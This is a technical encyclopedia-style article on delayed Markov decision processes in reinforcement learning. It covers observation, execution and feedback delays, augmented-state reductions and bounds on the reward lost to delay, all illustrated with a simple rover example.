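# Delayed Markov decision processes and acting on stale feedback

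## Decision problems in which information or actions arrive late

A delayed Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions when its observations, the effects of its actions, or its rewards arrive late. The model belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. It also overlaps with control engineering, where delay has long been regarded as a cause of instability. When Walsh, Nouri and colleagues published *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback* in 2007, there were already more than thirty years of work on the subject. The practical issue is how far an agent can rely on information about an earlier situation when acting in the present one.

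### The ordinary model, and a rover that sees late

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. Its defining assumption, the Markov property, is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so an agent that observes the current state can ignore everything that happened earlier.

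A rover moves along a row of six numbered cells. A rock lies in cell 5, and each step the rover spends there earns a reward of 1. No other cell earns a reward, and cell 6 is a sand pit the rover cannot leave. The rover has two commands, "stay" and "forward". "Stay" always works. "Forward" moves the rover one cell with probability 0.9; otherwise the wheels slip and it remains where it was.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in an ordinary MDP it needs only the present state as input. Here the sensible policy is "forward" in cells 1 to 4 and "stay" in cell 5. The value of a policy in a given state is the average total reward it earns from there on. If the process has no fixed end, this total could grow without limit, so later rewards are multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for each step of delay. A reward now counts in full, one at the next step is multiplied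 by γ, and one at the step after that by γ². With γ = 0.9, staying in cell 5 forever has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In cell 4 the same policy has a value of about 8.9, since the rover needs at least one step to reach the rock and sometimes slips. Many proofs avoid discounting by cutting the process into episodes of H steps and adding up the rewards in each.

Regret measures how much reward a learner loses because it starts without knowing the probabilities. The learner plays K episodes, usually with a better policy each time. If V₁, V₂, …, V_K are the values of those policies and V* is the value of the best possible policy, the regret is (V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_K). When there is a delay, V* can be defined with or without it. Lee and Jamieson (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Strategy for Delayed Observations in Online Reinforcement Learning*, compare the learner with the best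 policy that faces the same delay. Suppose the best policy without any delay would earn 8 per episode, the best policy under the delay earns 6, and the learner earns 5. The regret for that episode is 1. The other 2 are lost to the delay itself, and no amount of learning can recover them.

Suppose the rover now sees its position two steps late. It knows its starting position at step 1, receives nothing new at steps 2 and 3, and from step 4 onwards receives a reading at every step that is two steps old. Suppose the latest reading is cell 3 and the rover has sent "forward" twice since that reading was taken. Those two commands form its action queue, the actions it has chosen but whose results it has not yet seen. The reading and the queue together determine the probabilities for its present position. The rover is in cell 5 if both commands worked (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), in cell 4 if exactly one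 did (0.18), and still in cell 3 if neither did (0.01).

This distribution, called the belief, gives the probability of each possible present state given the last observed state and the queue of actions. For a delay of d steps, it is b(s) = P(s_t = s | s_{t−d}, a_{t−d}, …, a_{t−1}). Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, use the same idea for delays that vary. The last reading alone is not enough to serve as the state. If the rover treated "cell 3" as its state, the same command in that state would lead to different places depending on what was in the queue. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, describes this as a violation of the Markov property. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) attributes the mismatch to the agent picking its action from an old state while the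 reward and the next state come from the current one.

### Where the delay sits

In *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) distinguished between delays in observation, action and cost collection. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026) applies the same distinction to groups of agents, each of which may have its own kind and length of delay.

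Under an observation delay, the agent, like the rover above, sees at step t the state from step t − d. Walsh and colleagues had real rovers in mind, which operators on Earth can hardly steer directly because signals take so long. Lee and Jamieson attribute the lag in robots and self-driving cars to sensor processing, data transmission and computation. Animals also have observation delays. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, cites an estimate that motion information takes about 100 milliseconds to travel from the eye's photoreceptors to the higher visual areas of the brain.

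Under an execution delay, the agent sees the present state, but an action chosen at step t takes effect at step t + d. With d = 2, a rover correctly reads "cell 3" while its two previous commands have yet to take effect. Its new command will act on whatever position those two produce. The possible positions again have probabilities 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* names robotic manipulation, cloud computing and finance as fields where ignoring such a delay can lead to catastrophic failure.

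An agent also needs time to compute its choice after observing and before acting. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) deals with this delay in general-purpose robot policies, where the robot keeps moving during the computation. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) adds the observation, computation and action delays together, on the grounds that only their total matters for the decision. Like much of the literature, it then treats only observation delay.

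The reward complicates this a little. If the reward for the present step arrives on time but the state arrives late, the reward gives the agent information about the current state. For example, a rover that has just earned 1 must be in cell 5. Liotet points out that the reward adds no such information under an execution delay, because the agent already knows the current state. Liotet therefore delays the reward along with the state, as do Walsh and colleagues and Chen and colleagues.

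With feedback delay, the agent sees the current state whenever it acts, but the data it learns from arrive late. *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi, 2021) studies a model in which the states, actions and rewards from episode k become available only a random number of episodes later, and the learner must keep choosing policies without them. Its examples are a clinic that learns how a treatment went when the patient returns, a shop that sees a purchase long after a series of recommendations, and a wearable device that sends its data to another machine for heavy computation.

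### What the agent can tell about the delay

A constant delay is the easiest to reason about. Walsh and colleagues assume that the delay is constant and that the agent knows its length from the start. Delays in communication networks are less regular. Alves Neto lists shared channels, interference and changing traffic among the reasons why latency varies and some messages never arrive.

When the delay is random, with a maximum of D_max, papers make different assumptions about how observations arrive. Chen and colleagues assume that they arrive in order and at most one per step, although a separate part of their work allows some to be lost permanently. Lee and Jamieson allow several to arrive at once. Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, allow them to arrive out of order. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent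 for Environments with Random Delays* restores the order by letting the agent use an observation only after it has received and used all the earlier ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020), the observation delay can grow by at most one per step, because the latest observation gets one step older when nothing new arrives. A theorem proved under one of these assumptions may not hold under another, even if the average delay is the same.

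An agent can often work out how old an observation is, but it cannot work out how long its next action will be delayed because, as *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) points out, the delay may be caused by events after the agent chooses the action. That paper rounds the total time for observing, computing and acting up to a whole number of steps and treats that number as unobservable. Lee and Jamieson study two intermediate cases, one in which the agent knows the probabilities of the possible delays and one in which it must learn them.

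A reading can be time-stamped, as in "cell 3, at step 3", or anonymous, as in "cell 3". Without the step, the rover cannot tell which of its commands have run since the reading was taken, so it cannot compute the belief as above. *Blind Decision Making* (2020) assumes time-stamped observations. Liotet knew of no reinforcement learning work on anonymous observation or execution delays, although researchers had studied anonymous rewards in bandit problems, which are decision problems with a single state.

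### Acting on a stale state and learning from late records

The word "delay" covers two problems that have little in common. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, distinguish "delayed state observability", where the agent must act without seeing its current state, from "delayed feedback", where the delay affects only the information available for learning. A paper's title does not reliably show which problem it studies. Walsh and colleagues, for example, use "delayed feedback" in their title, but their agent cannot see its current state.

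Chen and colleagues describe late feedback as a setting in which the learner sends out a policy, the environment runs it for an episode using the current states, and the record comes back some episodes later. *Posterior Sampling with Delayed Feedback for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) notes that such a delay does not affect the episode in progress, only how the learner can use the data afterwards. Chen and colleagues themselves study almost the reverse problem. Their agent acts on old observations throughout the episode, but all outstanding observations arrive when it ends, so the data for learning are hardly late.

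Results for late feedback do not carry over to observation delays, or the reverse. Suppose the rover already knows the exact probabilities. Late feedback then does not harm its decisions, because it sees that it is in cell 5 and stays there. Under an observation delay, the same rover still has a 19 per cent chance of being somewhere other than cell 5 after its two "forward" commands, and more experience will not reduce that chance.

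The two problems also have different kinds of solution. An algorithm for late feedback produces a rule that maps the present state to an action. An agent with a stale state cannot use such a rule because it does not know the present state. It needs a rule that covers every combination of last reading and queued actions. With S states, A actions and a constant delay of d steps, there are S × A^d combinations, which is 24 for the rover at a delay of two steps and 6,144 at a delay of ten. Lancewicki and colleagues note that planning with a stale state is computationally hard in general, even when all probabilities are given, whereas their own algorithms handle late feedback efficiently. Two regret bounds that look alike may also measure different shortfalls, since one compares the learner with a policy that sees the present state and the other with a policy that does not.

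Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) deliberately add a feedback delay in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*. They evaluate the policy of episode k with data from the episodes that follow, keep updating the policy in the meantime, and treat the evaluation as delayed feedback. The resulting error is of the same order as the estimation error the learner already has, and the method improves on a regret bound that had stood for six years. By contrast, delaying the agent's view of the state can never raise the best achievable value, because an agent that sees the current state can always ignore it and use an older observation instead.

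A delayed consequence is a different problem from either of these. In chess, the twelfth move may decide a game that ends at the fortieth, but the player sees the board throughout and learns the result as soon as it occurs. An ordinary MDP already accounts for this because value adds up future rewards. The remaining difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier moves led to the result. Similarly, the rover in cell 1 gets no reward from its first "forward" for at least four steps, even though no message is late. Liotet, who distinguishes sparse rewards from late collection of rewards in this way, acknowledges that the distinction is unclear in one case, because a game that gives all its reward at the end can also be treated as one in which every step has its own reward and all of them arrive together at the last step.

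### Four responses, and the case of a late answer

Walsh and colleagues set out four basic ways to act on a stale state.

- The agent can wait until the reading has caught up with the present and then act as if there were no delay, which costs the rover three steps for every move and is impossible where the agent cannot stand still.
- It can follow a memoryless policy, which treats the old reading as current and, in the case above, sends the rover into the pit with probability 0.73.
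- It can plan on the augmented state, the last reading together with the queue, and so find the best policy that the delay permits, if the number of combinations is small enough.
- It can predict the present state from the reading and the queue and then act on the prediction, which for the rover means assuming cell 5 and staying there.

Late information can also come from a person. Suppose the rover sends an operator a picture taken at step t − d so that the operator can decide whether it should drive forward. Because of transmission time and the time the operator takes to decide, the reply "yes, forward" arrives at step t. The reply was right for cell 3, but the rover is now in cell 5, where driving forward leads into the pit. The same delay would have done no harm if the operator had replied that the rock was worth sampling, because the rover's movement does not change the rock.

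The type of delay problem depends on how the answer is used. If the learning program stores the answer as an evaluation of what the rover did at step t − d and adjusts later policies accordingly, the answer is late feedback, and its age matters little as long as it has the right time stamp. If the rover uses the answer as permission for what it does at step t, the rover is acting on a stale state, and the answer's value depends on what has changed since the picture was taken.

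## Proofs that a delayed problem can be rewritten as an ordinary one

Planning on the augmented state relies on a proof that for every MDP with a constant observation or execution delay, there is an ordinary MDP, with more states but no delay, whose best policy is also best for the delayed problem. Any method that solves ordinary MDPs can therefore solve the delayed problem, if it can handle the larger number of states.

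Liotet traces the approach back to Brooks and Leondes (1972), who treated an observation delay of one step. Bertsekas (1987) proved the result for constant execution delays, and Altman and Nain (1992) proved it for constant observation delays. Bander and White (1999) added noise, so that a reading could be wrong as well as late. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) combined delayed observations, actions and costs, and proved two reductions to an ordinary MDP, one for constant delays and one for random delays. In both, the new MDP differs from the delayed one only in the size of its state space. Their proofs rely on the idea that a cost can be counted at a different step from the one that caused it, as long as the discounting is adjusted for the difference.

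### Building the augmented state

When the rover has a delay of two steps, a latest reading of cell 3 and two "forward" commands in its queue, its augmented state is (3; forward, forward). This can serve as the state of an ordinary MDP only if it has the Markov property. That is, the augmented state and the next command must together determine the probabilities of the next augmented state and the expected reward, so that older information adds nothing.

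The reading gives the rover's position at step t − 2. Because the original problem has the Markov property, the rover's position at step t − 1 depended only on that position and the first queued command, and its position at step t depended only on its position at step t − 1 and the second command. How the rover reached cell 3 doesn't matter, so it can discard all earlier readings and commands.

Suppose the rover now sends "stay". One step later it receives the reading for step t − 1, which shows the result of the oldest command in the queue. The reading is cell 4 with probability 0.9 and cell 3 with probability 0.1. The oldest command then leaves the queue and "stay" joins at the end, so the new augmented state is (4; forward, stay) or (3; forward, stay).

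For a delay of d steps, the augmented state (s; a₁, a₂, …, a_d) and a new action a lead to (s′; a₂, …, a_d, a) with probability P(s′ | s, a₁). All other transitions have probability zero. The transition probabilities depend only on the current augmented state and the new action, so the Markov property holds. The new action first affects what the agent observes d + 1 steps later.

Lee and Jamieson track the last observed state and the queue through a six-step episode with a delay of two steps. The table below shows the same for a rover that starts in cell 2 and whose wheels slip on the second command.

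| Step | Latest reading | Queue | Belief about the present cell | New command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 2, from step 1 | empty | 2 (certain) | forward |
| 2 | cell 2, from step 1 | forward | 3 (0.9), 2 (0.1) | forward |
| 3 | cell 2, from step 1 | forward, forward | 4 (0.81), 3 (0.18), 2 (0.01) | forward |
| 4 | cell 3, from step 2 | forward, forward | 5 (0.81), 4 (0.18), 3 (0.01) | stay |
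| 5 | cell 3, from step 3 | forward, stay | 4 (0.9), 3 (0.1) | forward |
| 6 | cell 4, from step 4 | stay, forward | 5 (0.9), 4 (0.1) | stay |

The queue grows at steps 2 and 3 because no reading arrives. From step 4 on, one reading arrives and one command leaves the queue at every step, so the queue stays at two commands. The remaining readings arrive after the episode ends.

The latest reading is cell 3 at both step 4 and step 5, but the sensible commands differ. At step 4 the rover has probably reached the rock, so it stays. It is still in cell 4 because it slipped, but the slip shows up only at step 5, when a second reading of cell 3 arrives. By then the queue contains one "forward" and one "stay", so the rover is probably one cell short of the rock, and another "forward" cannot take it into the pit.

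The construction greatly increases the number of states. A problem with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5² = 500 augmented states at a delay of two steps and 20 × 5⁴ = 12,500 at a delay of four. Each further step multiplies the number by five, so planning soon requires a lot of computation. Including the shorter queues at the start of an episode brings the total for a delay of two to 620. But all the transition probabilities in the larger problem come from the 100 state-action pairs in the original, and Lee and Jamieson's learning algorithm estimates only the probabilities for those pairs.

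### Counting a reward whose state is unknown

An ordinary MDP also needs a reward for each state and action, and here the reward depends on a present position that the agent does not know. The usual solution is to average over the belief:

r̃(x, a) = Σ_z b(z | x) r(z, a),

where x is the augmented state, z runs over the possible present states, and b(z | x) is the probability of each. For (3; forward, forward) the result is 0.81, because the rover has a probability of 0.81 of being in cell 5 and earns nothing elsewhere. The rover never receives a payment of 0.81. It will receive 0 or 1, and the average is a number for use in planning.

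Alternatively, the planner can count each reward when the reading of its state arrives. The reward for the augmented state (s; a₁, …, a_d) is then r(s, a₁), the reward for the old state and the oldest queued action. In the example this is 0, since cell 3 earns nothing. The planner counts the reward for the present step two steps later, and it will be 1 with probability 0.81. Both methods therefore count the same expected rewards, but d steps apart. Liotet credits the proof that they are equivalent to Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht.

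With a discount factor γ, a delay of d steps multiplies each reward by an additional γ^d. A constant delay scales all rewards equally and so cannot change which policy is best, but when the delay varies, each reward needs its own correction. With γ = 0.9, a reward that the agent earns at step 10 and counts at step 13 is multiplied by an extra 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the planner has to divide by that factor to restore it. For a reward counted only one step late, the planner divides by 0.9. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht call this collecting costs asynchronously.

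The two accounts give the same best policy but may give different total rewards, because of what happens in the first d steps. Liotet illustrates this with an agent whose only action is to accelerate and whose reward is its speed. If several "accelerate" commands run before the delayed agent takes control, it earns more than an agent without delay, but only because it starts out faster.

The construction also requires each reward to arrive no earlier than its state, because an early reward reveals the rover's position. If rewards arrived early, the augmented state (4; forward, stay) would cover two situations that require different commands: the rover is in cell 5 and the early reward was 1, or the rover is still in cell 4 and the early reward was 0. The agent would then have to add the early rewards to its state.

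Liotet proves that an agent can lose reward by keeping only the belief and discarding the reading and the queue, even though the averaged reward depends only on the belief. His example has a delay of two steps and two routes that lead to the same belief, an even chance of being in either of two states. On one route, the random event happened at the first step, so the next reading will show which state the agent is in. On the other, it happened at the second step, so the agent has to wait one step longer to find out.

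An agent that knows its queue knows which route it took. On the first route, it starts with an action that lets it adapt to the coming reading, and earns 15 on average. On the second, it starts with the other action and earns 12.5. The routes are equally likely, so its average is 13.75. The belief contains the agent's probable position but not how soon the agent can check it. An agent that knows only the belief therefore has to start with the same action on both routes, and averages at most 12.5.

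Control theorists had already met a similar difficulty. Liotet recounts that Witsenhausen conjectured in 1971 that controllers that share information after a delay could replace the shared history with a belief about the current state. Varaiya and Walrand showed in 1978 that the conjecture is false for delays of more than one step.

### Random delays need a clock

When the delay varies, the last reading and the queue are not enough either, because the chance of a new reading can also depend on when the last one arrived. Suppose the gap between arrivals is either one step or three, with equal probability, and the rover's last reading is three steps old. If that reading has just arrived, the chance of a new one at the next step is one half. If it arrived two steps ago, when it was one step old, the gap must be three steps, so a new reading will come at the next step.

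The reading and the three queued commands may be identical in the two cases, but the rover has more reason to hold back in the second because it is about to learn where it is. Lee and Jamieson therefore use an augmented state with three parts: the last observed state, the queue, and the number of steps since the last arrival. The chance that a reading arrives now is the probability of a gap of exactly this length divided by the probability of a gap at least this long. With a constant delay, the third part is unnecessary because the agent knows in advance when each reading will arrive.

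The model lets the length of the gap depend on the last observed state and the action that followed, but not on the unseen state that resulted. With this restriction, a missing reading adds no information about the rover's position. If the rover's signal were weaker in cell 5, a missing reading would be evidence that the rover was there, and the belief update would have to include that evidence.

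Lee and Jamieson also give a six-step example in which two states arrive together. The state of step 2 arrives at step 3, nothing arrives at steps 4 and 5, and the states of steps 3 and 4 both arrive at step 6. Until then, the agent has not seen the results of its actions from steps 2 to 5. The new states show the results of the actions of steps 2 and 3, so the augmented state now consists of the state of step 4 and the actions of steps 4 and 5. The agent no longer needs the state of step 3 to predict the present state, but it can still use it to learn the transition probabilities.

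To fit this into an ordinary MDP, Lee and Jamieson process the arrivals one at a time. They add intermediate states in which the agent does not act and no time passes. One kind draws the next observed state from its transition probabilities. The other randomly determines whether another reading follows within the same step.

Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht allowed at most one arrival per step. If readings also arrive in order, the delay can never shrink during an episode. A rover that is three steps behind can receive only the next reading at each step, while time also advances one step, so it stays at least three steps behind. If several readings can arrive in the same step, the rover can catch up.

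Liotet considers a different kind of random delay, in which each state is delayed independently by up to D_max steps and a newer observation can arrive before an older one. The augmented state consists of the most recent state observed, the age of that observation and the last D_max actions. From the age, the agent can work out how long each missing observation has been delayed and the chance that it arrives next. Both constructions add a measure of time to the state, but the measure they need depends on how the delays arise.

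In some systems the agent can influence the age of its information. *Sampling to Achieve the Goal* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) considers a decision-maker who chooses when a remote sensor takes its next reading. The sensor takes no new reading while the previous one is in transit, and the decision-maker repeats the same action until a reading arrives. Because the action doesn't change during that time, the state only has to include the reading, its transit time and the repeated action. With 20 states, 5 actions and transit times of one to four steps, there are 400 combinations, compared with 12,500 for a constant delay of four. This smaller state space requires the decision-maker to give up the flexibility to change actions between readings.

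In *Networked Markov Decision Processes With Delays*, Adlakha, Lall and Goldsmith (2011) proved that a central controller also needs only a finite history of readings and actions when several MDPs influence one another over delayed links. The length of that history depends on the delays and on which parts of the network are connected, and it does not grow with time.

### Late observations and late actions

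Constant observation and execution delays lead to the same augmented MDP. In both cases, the agent knows a state, can no longer change the d actions that follow it, and is choosing the action after those. For the rover, (3; forward, forward) gives the same probabilities whether the two commands have already run (observation delay) or are about to run (execution delay).

Observation and execution delays add up. Liotet cites Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht for the proof that an observation delay of d₁ and an execution delay of d₂ require a queue of d₁ + d₂ actions. A rover that sees one step late and responds one step late therefore has the same planning problem as one that sees two steps late and responds at once.

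The equivalence can fail when delays are random. A random observation delay changes only what the agent knows, and every action still runs once, at its own step. Random execution delays, however, can change which actions run. If the rover sends "forward" at step 4 with a delay of two steps and "stay" at step 5 with a delay of one, both come due at step 6, and there may be nothing to run at step 5. The model then needs an extra rule for what the rover does when two commands coincide and when none is due, and different rules produce different problems. Observation delays need no such rule, because two readings that arrive together do not conflict. Liotet notes that proofs of equivalence exist only for particular kinds of random delay, including one proof by Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht.

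### Whether the step number can replace the queue

In *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021) compare two classes of policy under execution delay. A history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened so far. A Markov policy, in their sense, uses only the present state and the step number, so it may choose different actions in the same state at different times. Their theorem states that for every history-dependent policy there is a Markov policy with the same probabilities. They conclude that an agent can restrict itself to Markov policies without losing reward, which seems to make the queue unnecessary. A second theorem states that such a policy need not choose at random.

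In simple cases, a rule can use the step number instead of the queue. Suppose the rover is in cell 4, its wheels never slip, its commands take effect one step late, and a "stay" is pending. It should send "forward" at step 1. At step 2 it is still in cell 4, because only the "stay" has run, but it should now send "stay", since the "forward" is about to take it to the rock. A rule that uses only the cell can't produce both commands reliably. If it always sends "forward" from cell 4, the rover ends up in the pit, and if it always sends "stay", the rover never leaves. Choosing at random risks one or the other. A rule that also uses the step number works, because here the step number determines what is in the queue.

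Derman and colleagues give a different example to support the claim that fixed rules can fall short, but it does not show this. The example has two states and two actions. At every step the state switches with probability 0.8, whatever the agent does, and the agent earns 1 if its action matches the state. With a discount factor of 0.5 and ten steps, they simulated every deterministic rule of each type. At a delay of one step, the best fixed rule earned 1.59 and the best time-varying rule 1.82. But because the actions do not affect the state, an agent that has to choose one step ahead can do no better than predict a switch, which is right 80 per cent of the time. Over an unlimited number of steps this earns 0.8 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 1.6, which is also what their formula gives for fixed rules. Using the step number or the full history cannot raise this total. They tested about a million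 time-varying rules, and the highest of so many noisy simulated totals will tend to be too high, which may account for the 1.82.

The larger claim, that a Markov policy never loses reward, fails in a small game with an execution delay of one step, where the agent must choose each action one step before it takes effect. A lamp lights up on the left or the right at step 1, with equal probability. At step 2 it is on the same side with probability 0.9. At step 3 it moves to whichever side the agent pointed to at step 2. The agent earns 1 for pointing at the lamp at step 2 and another 1 for doing so at step 3. The state includes the step number, so the game is an ordinary MDP apart from the delay.

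At step 1 the agent should choose to point at the side where it sees the lamp, which will be right with probability 0.9. At step 2 an agent that knows its queue can tell where it is about to point, and therefore where the lamp will be at step 3, so it chooses the same side again and is certain to be right, for a total of 1.9. An agent that knows only the lamp's present position and the step number doesn't know what is in its queue, so its best choice is the side where the lamp is now. That matches the queued action with probability 0.9, for a total of 1.8. The agent could make its queue predictable by always pointing left, but it would then earn only 1.5.

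The theorem does not rule this out, because it equates the probabilities of each pair of an action and the state in which the agent chose it, whereas the reward depends on the action and the state in which it takes effect. In the lamp game, an agent could choose at step 2 to point at the lamp's current side with probability 0.9 and at the other side otherwise. This reproduces the better agent's probabilities for every pair of action and state at the time of choosing, but earns only 1.72. The proof also assumes that, given the starting state, the action that runs at a step is independent of the state at that step. This fails at step 2 of the game, where the two agree 90 per cent of the time instead of the 50 per cent that independence would give.

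Liotet reads the theorem more narrowly, as a statement about agents that already ignore the queue. Such agents can do better with a rule that changes over time than with a fixed one, as the rover in cell 4 shows. To get the best possible reward, an agent still needs, in general, either the queue or enough history to reconstruct it.

Derman and colleagues' algorithm, Delayed-Q, also uses the queue. At each step, it starts from the present state and applies a learned model of the environment to each pending action in turn to predict the state in which its new action will take effect. It then chooses an action suited to that state. They describe the result as a time-varying Markov policy, since the same present state can lead to different actions at different steps, but the choice varies because the pending actions have changed.

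## Proofs about the reward a delay costs

Planning on the augmented state finds the best policy that a delay allows, but that policy may still earn less reward than one that uses the present state. This loss remains even when the agent already knows every probability.

Liotet proves that a longer delay never raises the best achievable reward, which earlier work had assumed without proof. The proof relies on an agent always being able to hold an observation and use it later. The two processes must have the same probabilities for the first state and for the commands that run before either agent takes control. Otherwise the longer delay can allow a higher reward, as it does for the accelerating agent.

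The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and it allows the loss to be zero.

### A state that switches at random

*Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* describes a two-state game that has an exact solution for every delay. The agent earns 1 for matching the state, which its actions cannot influence. The state switches at each step with probability p, where p is between 0.5 and 1.

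Let q_d be the probability that the state is the same as it was d steps ago, so that q₀ = 1. After one more step, the state matches the original if it matched before and did not switch, or if it differed before and did switch:

q_{d+1} = (1 − p) q_d + p (1 − q_d).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives q_{d+1} − ½ = (1 − 2p)(q_d − ½). Each step therefore multiplies the distance from one half by 1 − 2p, and

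q_d = ½ + ½ (1 − 2p)^d.

Since p is at least 0.5, the factor 1 − 2p is negative or zero. The state is more likely to be the same as before when the delay is even, and the other one when it is odd. The agent should act on the more likely state, which is correct with probability (1 + (2p − 1)^d) / 2.

This probability is the same at every step, so the return is the probability multiplied by 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ):

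return = (1 + (2p − 1)^d) / (2(1 − γ)).

The sum starts at the first step on which the agent's own choice takes effect. Without a delay the agent is always right and earns 1/(1 − γ), so with a delay of d steps it earns a fraction (1 + (2p − 1)^d) / 2 of the undelayed return. With p = 0.9, this is 90 per cent at a delay of one step, about 66 per cent at five and 55 per cent at ten, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

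Derman and colleagues state the formula for fixed rules, but no other rule can exceed it either, because using the step number or older readings doesn't help in this game.

The formula also gives the value of a late answer, although Derman and colleagues apply it only to returns. Suppose the agent asks someone which action is right and, at step t, receives a correct answer for the state at step t − d. The table shows the value of that answer at step t when p = 0.9.

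| Delay | Chance that the answer is still right | Chance that the opposite is right | Best use of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | reverse it |
| 2 | 82% | 18% | follow it |
| 3 | 24% | 76% | reverse it |
| 5 | 34% | 66% | reverse it |
| 10 | 55% | 45% | follow it |

At odd delays, the best action is the opposite of the delayed answer, even though that answer was correct when it was given. A memoryless policy, which can work well in practice according to Liotet, would follow a one-step-old answer here and be wrong nine times out of ten. It would do much better with a two-step-old answer.

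The agent has to know how old the answer is to reverse it at the right times. Suppose the delay is four or five steps with equal probability and the agent cannot tell which. If it always follows the answer, it is right with probability (0.705 + 0.336) / 2, or about 0.52, which is hardly better than guessing. If the answer carried a time stamp, the agent could follow it in one case and reverse it in the other, and would be right with probability 0.68.

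The equation for q_d also holds for p below 0.5. With p = 0.1, the state rarely switches, and the factor 1 − 2p is 0.8 instead of −0.8. The best use of the answer is right exactly as often as with p = 0.9, but it is now best to follow the answer at every delay, so not knowing whether it is four or five steps old does not reduce the reward.

How often the state changes does not determine how useful an old observation is. Suppose a two-state process switches with probability p at each step. When p = 1, an observation from a thousand steps ago is as useful as a fresh one, because the agent only has to check whether the delay is odd or even. When p = 0.5, the state switches half as often on average, but an observation is useless after one step.

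### Two sources of loss

In the switching game, actions have no influence on the state. In most problems they do, and a delay can then also lead the agent into worse states. Chen and colleagues separate these two effects in a bound on the gap, the difference between the best value without a delay and the best value with one. For an episode of H steps and rewards of at most 1, the bound has the form

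gap ≤ Σ_h (I_h + 2D_h),

where h runs over the steps.

The first term, I_h, is the immediate reward that the agent misses because it doesn't know the present state. For a given augmented state x it is

Σ_s b(s | x) max_a r(s, a) − max_a Σ_s b(s | x) r(s, a).

In the first term of this expression, the agent sees the state and then picks the best action for it. In the second, it has to pick one action for all the states it might be in, so the second term is never larger than the first. I_h averages the difference over the augmented states, weighting each one by the smaller of the probabilities that the delayed and undelayed policies reach it.

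The second term, D_h, measures how differently the two policies distribute their visits over augmented states. It is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of augmented states. D_h is zero if the delayed and undelayed policies have the same distribution over states and queues.

In the switching game, the agent's actions don't affect the next state, so all of the loss comes from not knowing the present state. An agent that saw the present state would earn 1 per step. With a delay of one step, the best single action earns 0.9 on average, so the loss is 0.1 per step.

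The rover's reward, by contrast, depends only on the cell it is in, so knowing the cell would not raise the reward for the present step. The delay lowers its total reward because it spends more time in the wrong cell. Suppose it starts in cell 4, next to the rock, in a long episode. It sends "forward" once and should then send "stay" until it learns whether the wheels slipped, because a second "forward" would probably take it into the pit. An undelayed rover that slips can try again at once, but a rover with a delay of d steps has to wait d steps longer and so loses d rewards per slip. On average there are 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 slips before the first success, so the expected loss is d/9, which is about 0.2 rewards at a delay of two steps and 1.1 at a delay of ten.

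The bound of Chen and colleagues is more useful for understanding where the loss comes from than for estimating its size, because their proof assumes that both policies always take the action with the highest expected immediate reward. A good policy often gives up some reward now to earn more later. For example, if driving used up fuel, a rover would skip some rewards to save fuel for larger ones.

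*Blind Decision Making* contains a bound of another kind, which does not depend on the length of the delay at all. It concerns a policy that works out the long-run value of each action in each possible present state, as if there were no delay from the next step on, and then picks the action with the highest average over the belief. Compared with the undelayed optimum, also averaged over the belief, this policy loses at most

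(1 − 1/A) R_max / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest possible reward for one step. The proof relies on the fact that, if rewards are never negative, the best single action is worth at least 1/A of what the agent could get by choosing separately for each state. With two actions that is one half, the same as guessing in the switching game. But the bound adds up the worst case over all future steps and soon becomes too large to mean anything. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, it allows a loss of 50, although no policy can earn more than 10. When rewards cannot be negative, it gives no information once γ reaches 1/A.

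### Why predictable changes cost nothing

If the rover's wheels never slip, each command has one possible result. A rover with a reading of cell 3 and two "forward" commands in its queue must be in cell 5. It can choose the action an undelayed rover would choose there and reach the same next cell. The rover would learn nothing new from seeing its present state, and it visits the same cells as the undelayed rover, so neither source of loss remains. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap is zero whenever every transition is deterministic.

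This argument holds for a delay of any number of steps d, because the agent can apply the known rules d times and get an exact result. The rover in cell 1 could even do without readings, since four "forward" commands followed by "stay" would always be right.

But the agent has to know where it started. If the rover could have started in cell 1 or cell 4, it cannot tell how many "forward" commands are safe until the first reading arrives. After that it can calculate its position exactly. Liotet makes a similar exception, describing the best delayed and undelayed values in a deterministic process as identical apart from the shift at the beginning.

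Small amounts of randomness build up over the delay. Suppose each action has one likely result, which occurs with probability at least 1 − ε. With a delay of d steps, the agent can predict the present state by assuming the likely result at each step, and all d predictions will be right with probability at least (1 − ε)^d. With ε = 0.01, this lower bound is about 90 per cent for a delay of ten steps and 37 per cent for a delay of a hundred.

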